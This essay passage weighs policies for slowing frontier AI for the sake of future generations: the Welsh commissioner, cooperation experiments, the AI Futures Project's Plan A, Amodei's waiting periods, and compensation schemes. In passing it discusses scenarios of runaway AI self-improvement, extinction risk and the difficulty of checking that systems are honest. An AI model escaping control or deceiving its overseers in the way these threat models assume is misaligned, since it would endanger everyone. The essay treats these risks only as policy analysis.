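The *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015* requires public bodies to work towards seven long-term goals, such as a healthier and a more equal Wales. It also created a Future Generations Commissioner to advocate for future people and monitor the public bodies' work. The commissioner can review a body's plans, require it to provide information unless another law forbids this, and recommend a different course. The body must take all reasonable steps to follow the recommendation unless it has good reason not to or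 chooses an alternative.

These exceptions mean that the commissioner can demand an answer but cannot compel a decision. In March 2026 the Welsh Government (2026) replied individually to 46 of his recommendations. Much of the office's work is advice, which it gave 492 times in one year (Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *A year of impact powering change*). Advice sometimes helps to change a large decision. In 2019 Wales cancelled a motorway that the then commissioner had opposed, although cost was also a reason. But ten years after the Act, Wales had cut funding for preventing illness while its hospitals struggled with patients who were already ill. The commissioner called this "an act of collective self-sabotage" (BBC's *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*).

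The UN's Declaration on Future Generations, which governments adopted in September 2024, is weaker still. It commits them to take later generations into account, but no court can enforce it. The scientific panel and yearly dialogue on AI that the General Assembly set up in 2025 came from a companion agreement on digital technology. Neither the Act nor the Declaration seems to have changed a decision about frontier AI so far. The Act covers a Welsh health board that buys diagnostic software but not a company that trains a model in California.

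A guardian for future generations with real power over AI would raise a democratic problem. People born in 2100 can't appoint, correct or dismiss her, so if she vetoed a system on their behalf, she would be imposing her own opinion on people who do have a vote. She might also be wrong about what future people would want. They might be grateful that she prevented a disaster, or they might have preferred the cures and wealth she held back. A technology executive could claim the same authority by saying that billions of future people need him to hurry.

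Defenders of such offices can reply that present voters already decide how later people will live without asking them, so leaving those people without an advocate is not neutral. We also let guardians speak for small children, who didn't choose them. And a commissioner with the Welsh powers doesn't take decisions away from voters, because elected ministers can overrule the commissioner if they explain why. This is a good defence of an office that advises, but not of one that can veto decisions. An AI regulator could borrow the model by publishing what each major release might mean for people in 2100 and letting an independent office question its reasoning.

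### Experiments with later generations

Voters may also protect later generations without an advocate. In *Cooperating with the Future* (2014), Oliver Hauser, David Rand and colleagues put online players into groups of five, each with a pool of 100 units worth real money. Each player could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or less, the pool refilled for the next group, but if it took more, all later groups got nothing. Most players took a sustainable share of 10 or less, but a selfish minority took far more, so the pool was almost always exhausted.

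One selfish player is enough to push the group over the limit of 50, since four people taking 10 and one taking 20 makes 60. In another version, each player voted on an amount and everyone received the median, or middle, vote, and the groups consistently preserved the pool. For example, if the votes are 10, 10, 10, 20 and 20, everyone gets 10 and the group takes 50.

Suppose two people in three would choose 10 and the rest would choose 20. If five people each take what they like, they stay within the limit only if all of them choose 10, which has a probability of about 13 per cent. With a median vote, only three of them need to choose 10, which raises the probability to about 79 per cent. Voting also reassured players who were willing to hold back only if others did.

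It failed when it bound only part of the group. If three players must take 10 units each and the other two, who are not bound, take 20 each, the total is 70. To save the pool, the three would have to take only about 3 units each.

Frontier AI looks more like this last version, because a vote in one country doesn't bind developers in another. The players also knew exactly how much they could safely take, but nobody knows how fast AI can safely advance, and voters who care equally about the future may disagree about it. The players gave up only a little money, whereas a voter who agrees to wait for a cure may die before it comes. The experiment is good evidence that most people will make a modest sacrifice for strangers who come later, and that exemptions can ruin the result, but it is much weaker evidence about large sacrifices.

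In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo and others have developed Future Design, a method in which some participants speak as members of a later generation. *Negotiating with the Future* (Kamijo and colleagues, 2017) tested this in a laboratory game. Groups of three chose between more money for themselves and an option that left later groups better off. In ordinary groups, 28 per cent of participants chose the sustainable option, compared with 60 per cent in groups where someone represented the later ones. The town of Yahaba has used the method in its planning, with some residents speaking as inhabitants of 2060.

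A regulator could cheaply try representing future people by having two of its ten advisers argue as people born in 2060. That would make future people harder to forget, but it wouldn't show what they would want. One adviser might argue for caution as the survivor of a catastrophe that the regulator failed to prevent, and the other for speed as a woman whose grandmother lived because a cure came early. The method is easier to use for residents planning a town's water supply, because people in 2060 will certainly want water.

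### Slowing the frontier while using what exists

Present people lose less from a delay if they can get much of what AI offers while they wait. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind several of the fast timelines, published the most detailed plan of this kind, Plan A, as a scenario in July 2026 (*AI 2040*). In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to delay superintelligence from about 2030, when AI companies would otherwise have reached it, to 2040. The two countries also make all AI research public, so that dozens of companies can catch up and none can race in secret.

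ITmedia's *Avoiding ruin from AI requires a US–China agreement* describes a scenario in which training of new models stops at first, while people keep using the existing ones. From 2030 to 2035, AI may improve up to the level of the best human experts. It then stays at that level until researchers can reliably train honest systems and check that they have succeeded. By 2035, AI and robots do about 85 per cent of all work, the economy doubles every year, and each American receives a "Citizen's Dividend" of around $1 million a year.

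No government should base its budget on those figures, but the plan could benefit living people even with far less growth. A ten-year delay would lead to at most 620 million deaths that a superintelligence might have prevented, as many as would be expected from a 7.6-percentage-point rise in extinction risk. If expert-level AI prevented half of those deaths during the wait, present people would benefit as long as the plan lowered extinction risk by more than 3.8 points. Semafor argues that even without expert-level AI, existing models could drive years of growth once there are enough data centres to run them.

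The most serious objection is about enforcement. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that the world keeps building computers throughout the delay. Those computers would make present people rich, but they would also make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. On his reading of the plan, computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase would make runaway self-improvement by AI about five times as fast. Four such increases would make it some 600 times as fast, so if the deal broke down in 2040, a process that would once have taken a year might take a day.

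Plan A tries to deter cheating by putting America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the other side could destroy them. Davidson doubts that either country would do so. If the United States cheated, China could attack and lose its own data centres in return, or it could hold back and join the race. The damage from an attack would be immediate and certain, and would probably have to include chip and robot factories. Nuclear deterrence works because fear of retaliation prevents an attack, but here that fear would discourage the attack that the agreement depends on.

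The effect of a deal on extinction risk could depend heavily on whether it lasts. Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk is 20 per cent without a deal, 5 per cent if a deal lasts ten years and 60 per cent if it breaks down.

| Yearly chance that the deal breaks down | Chance that it breaks down within ten years | Overall risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 8% |
| 1.5% | 14% | 13% |
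| 3% | 26% | 19% |

If the agreement had a 3 per cent chance of breaking down each year, present people would gain almost nothing from waiting ten years, and future generations would hardly be safer. A slightly more durable agreement would help both. Davidson suggests stopping the construction of new computers and letting software improve slowly instead. That would make a breakdown less dangerous, but it would probably give present people less growth, and he thinks systems built this way would be harder to check.

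Finding the computers is easier than punishing anyone who cheats. The plan would require inspections of chip factories, large buyers and data centres. Some critics called this a surveillance state, but Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the inspections to the existing rules for medicines such as Xanax. The AI Futures Project recommends the plan as the least bad one it knows, but doesn't expect governments to adopt it.

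### An extra year or two

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants a much shorter delay. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment research. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that matter, but that researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. This is close to Bostrom's advice to pause late. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside every leading company, then having companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, then coordinating with rival states.

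In a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws that include a "waiting period", initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to help build the next one. He said Anthropic itself would try 14 days.

These measures are far too small to provide a year. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports estimates from the AI Futures Project's model. If the longer waiting period began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and nearly all office work three and a half to five months later. A 14-day waiting period would cause delays of about two and four weeks, respectively. The estimates are very uncertain and come from a group that wants a longer slowdown, but they would have to be several times too low for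 the waiting period to provide a year. Häggström (2026), who thinks developers need the world's consent to take the risk at all, is scornful of the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

The next table compares the proposals, assuming each would delay superintelligence by as long as it would delay office automation. The last column shows how much each delay would have to lower the risk of extinction to prevent more deaths among people alive today than it caused.

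| Proposal | Delay | Present deaths, at most | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | About 4 weeks | 5 million | 0.06 points |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | Up to 5 months | 26 million | 0.3 points |
| Amodei's "year or two" | 2 years | 124 million | 1.5 points |
| Plan A | 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 points |

Any delay that meets this standard also benefits future generations, because a much smaller reduction in risk is enough to justify delay for their sake. As long as research is quickly making AI safer, people who consider only those alive today can therefore support the same policy as people who also consider future generations.

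Lifland mainly objects that a year or two won't be enough. He doesn't think researchers are that close to knowing how to align a superintelligence, and a slowdown of many years would outlast America's lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate, and resume only if China refused a deal. Amodei answers that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because the benefits of advanced AI are so large and authoritarian states must not build it first.

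Both need some cooperation from governments that have shown little interest in slowing down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's first proposal and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to coordinate on safety, which gives the Chinese government an obvious reason to be suspicious. The two countries have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this falls far short of inspecting each other's data centres.

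### Medical and defensive uses first

Another approach is to speed up the uses of AI that help people most and slow down the development of systems that endanger them. Supporters point to AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists can use it to study diseases, and it could not take control from people. If specialised programs like this could provide most of the expected cures, patients would lose very little from a delay in developing general systems.

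Some advocates of faster development reply that specialised medical AI cannot replace general systems. New treatments need laboratories, factories and supply chains as well as discoveries. More spending on medical research could not have produced an MRI scanner in 1925, because the scanner's magnets needed industries that did not exist, such as large-scale production of liquid helium. General AI agents could do many of the jobs needed to build such industries. On this view, the same abilities make these agents both useful and dangerous, so we can't remove the danger and keep the benefit.

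The objection is convincing about ending ageing, which might require progress in dozens of fields at once. But if medicine depends so heavily on factories and clinics, a superintelligence would not deliver its cures immediately either, so each year's delay in building it would cause fewer deaths. A government also does not have to choose between protein software and superintelligence. Penda's clinics used a general model, and the improvement came when managers coached the staff who used it. A health ministry could pay for more of that and speed up its trials of new drugs while frontier training slowed down.

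Defensive uses include finding new pathogens in wastewater, designing vaccines and repairing software. Shulman and Thornley's programme already includes some of these because their benefits to people alive today are enough to justify the cost. But a model that helps a hospital find flaws in its software can also help a thief find them. A government could let defenders use the model first, but the head start has to be long enough. If a model finds 1,000 serious flaws in hospital software and engineers can repair 100 a week, they need ten weeks to fix them all. A two-week head start would leave 800 for attackers to find. Defenders in poorer countries may need longer, and the delay will not bind a rival state that has a similar model of its own.

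### Paying the people who lose

Any of these policies will leave some present people worse off, and a government can compensate some of them. One small American scheme, the AI Dividend, began by offering $1,000 a month for a year to between 25 and 50 workers who had lost pay, jobs or opportunities to AI (Thubron, in *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI*). Its initial $300,000 would cover 25 workers. The organisers hope AI companies will contribute more.

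In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a much larger measure, a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in firms that use AI. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, objects that OpenAI did not say where the money would come from, that the higher taxes on capital it also proposed would discourage investment, and that governments already manage pension money badly. The tax objection is weaker for anyone who wants frontier development to slow down, though a broad tax would also affect companies that make useful tools for clinics. A narrower tax on the largest training runs would mostly spare those companies.

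Compensation also has to last. Rich countries support millions of elderly and disabled people who don't work, so permanent payments are possible. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* points out that these payments depend on taxpayers continuing to support the system, and that people might reasonably want a stronger guarantee. Today, workers can strike if a government treats them badly. If AI did 85 per cent of the work, a strike would achieve little, and a later government could cut the dividend. Owning shares might give people more security than a yearly payment, although a government can confiscate shares too.

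Money is also a poor substitute for health. In a trial that Altman organised, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month and could spend more on food and housing, but their physical health did not improve significantly. The residents of South Memphis would gain more from clean turbines than from a cheque. Patients who die during a delay can't be compensated. A government could save other people instead, and at $4,000 each, saving 62 million to match the deaths in a year's delay would cost about $250 billion. But this would not help the patients who died, and mosquito nets could never save that many people, since malaria kills only about 600,000 a year.

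When money can compensate for a loss, the people who benefit later could help pay the compensation. The philosopher John Broome has proposed this for climate change. A government would borrow to compensate those who bear the cost of cutting emissions now, and later generations would repay the debt because they inherit a safer planet. Similarly, if slower AI development left people in 2060 both safer and richer, they could repay what the government had borrowed to retrain workers and fund clinics during the delay, and still be better off than if there had been no delay. But they would have had no say in the loan, and if the promised growth never came, they would inherit the debt without the wealth to repay it.
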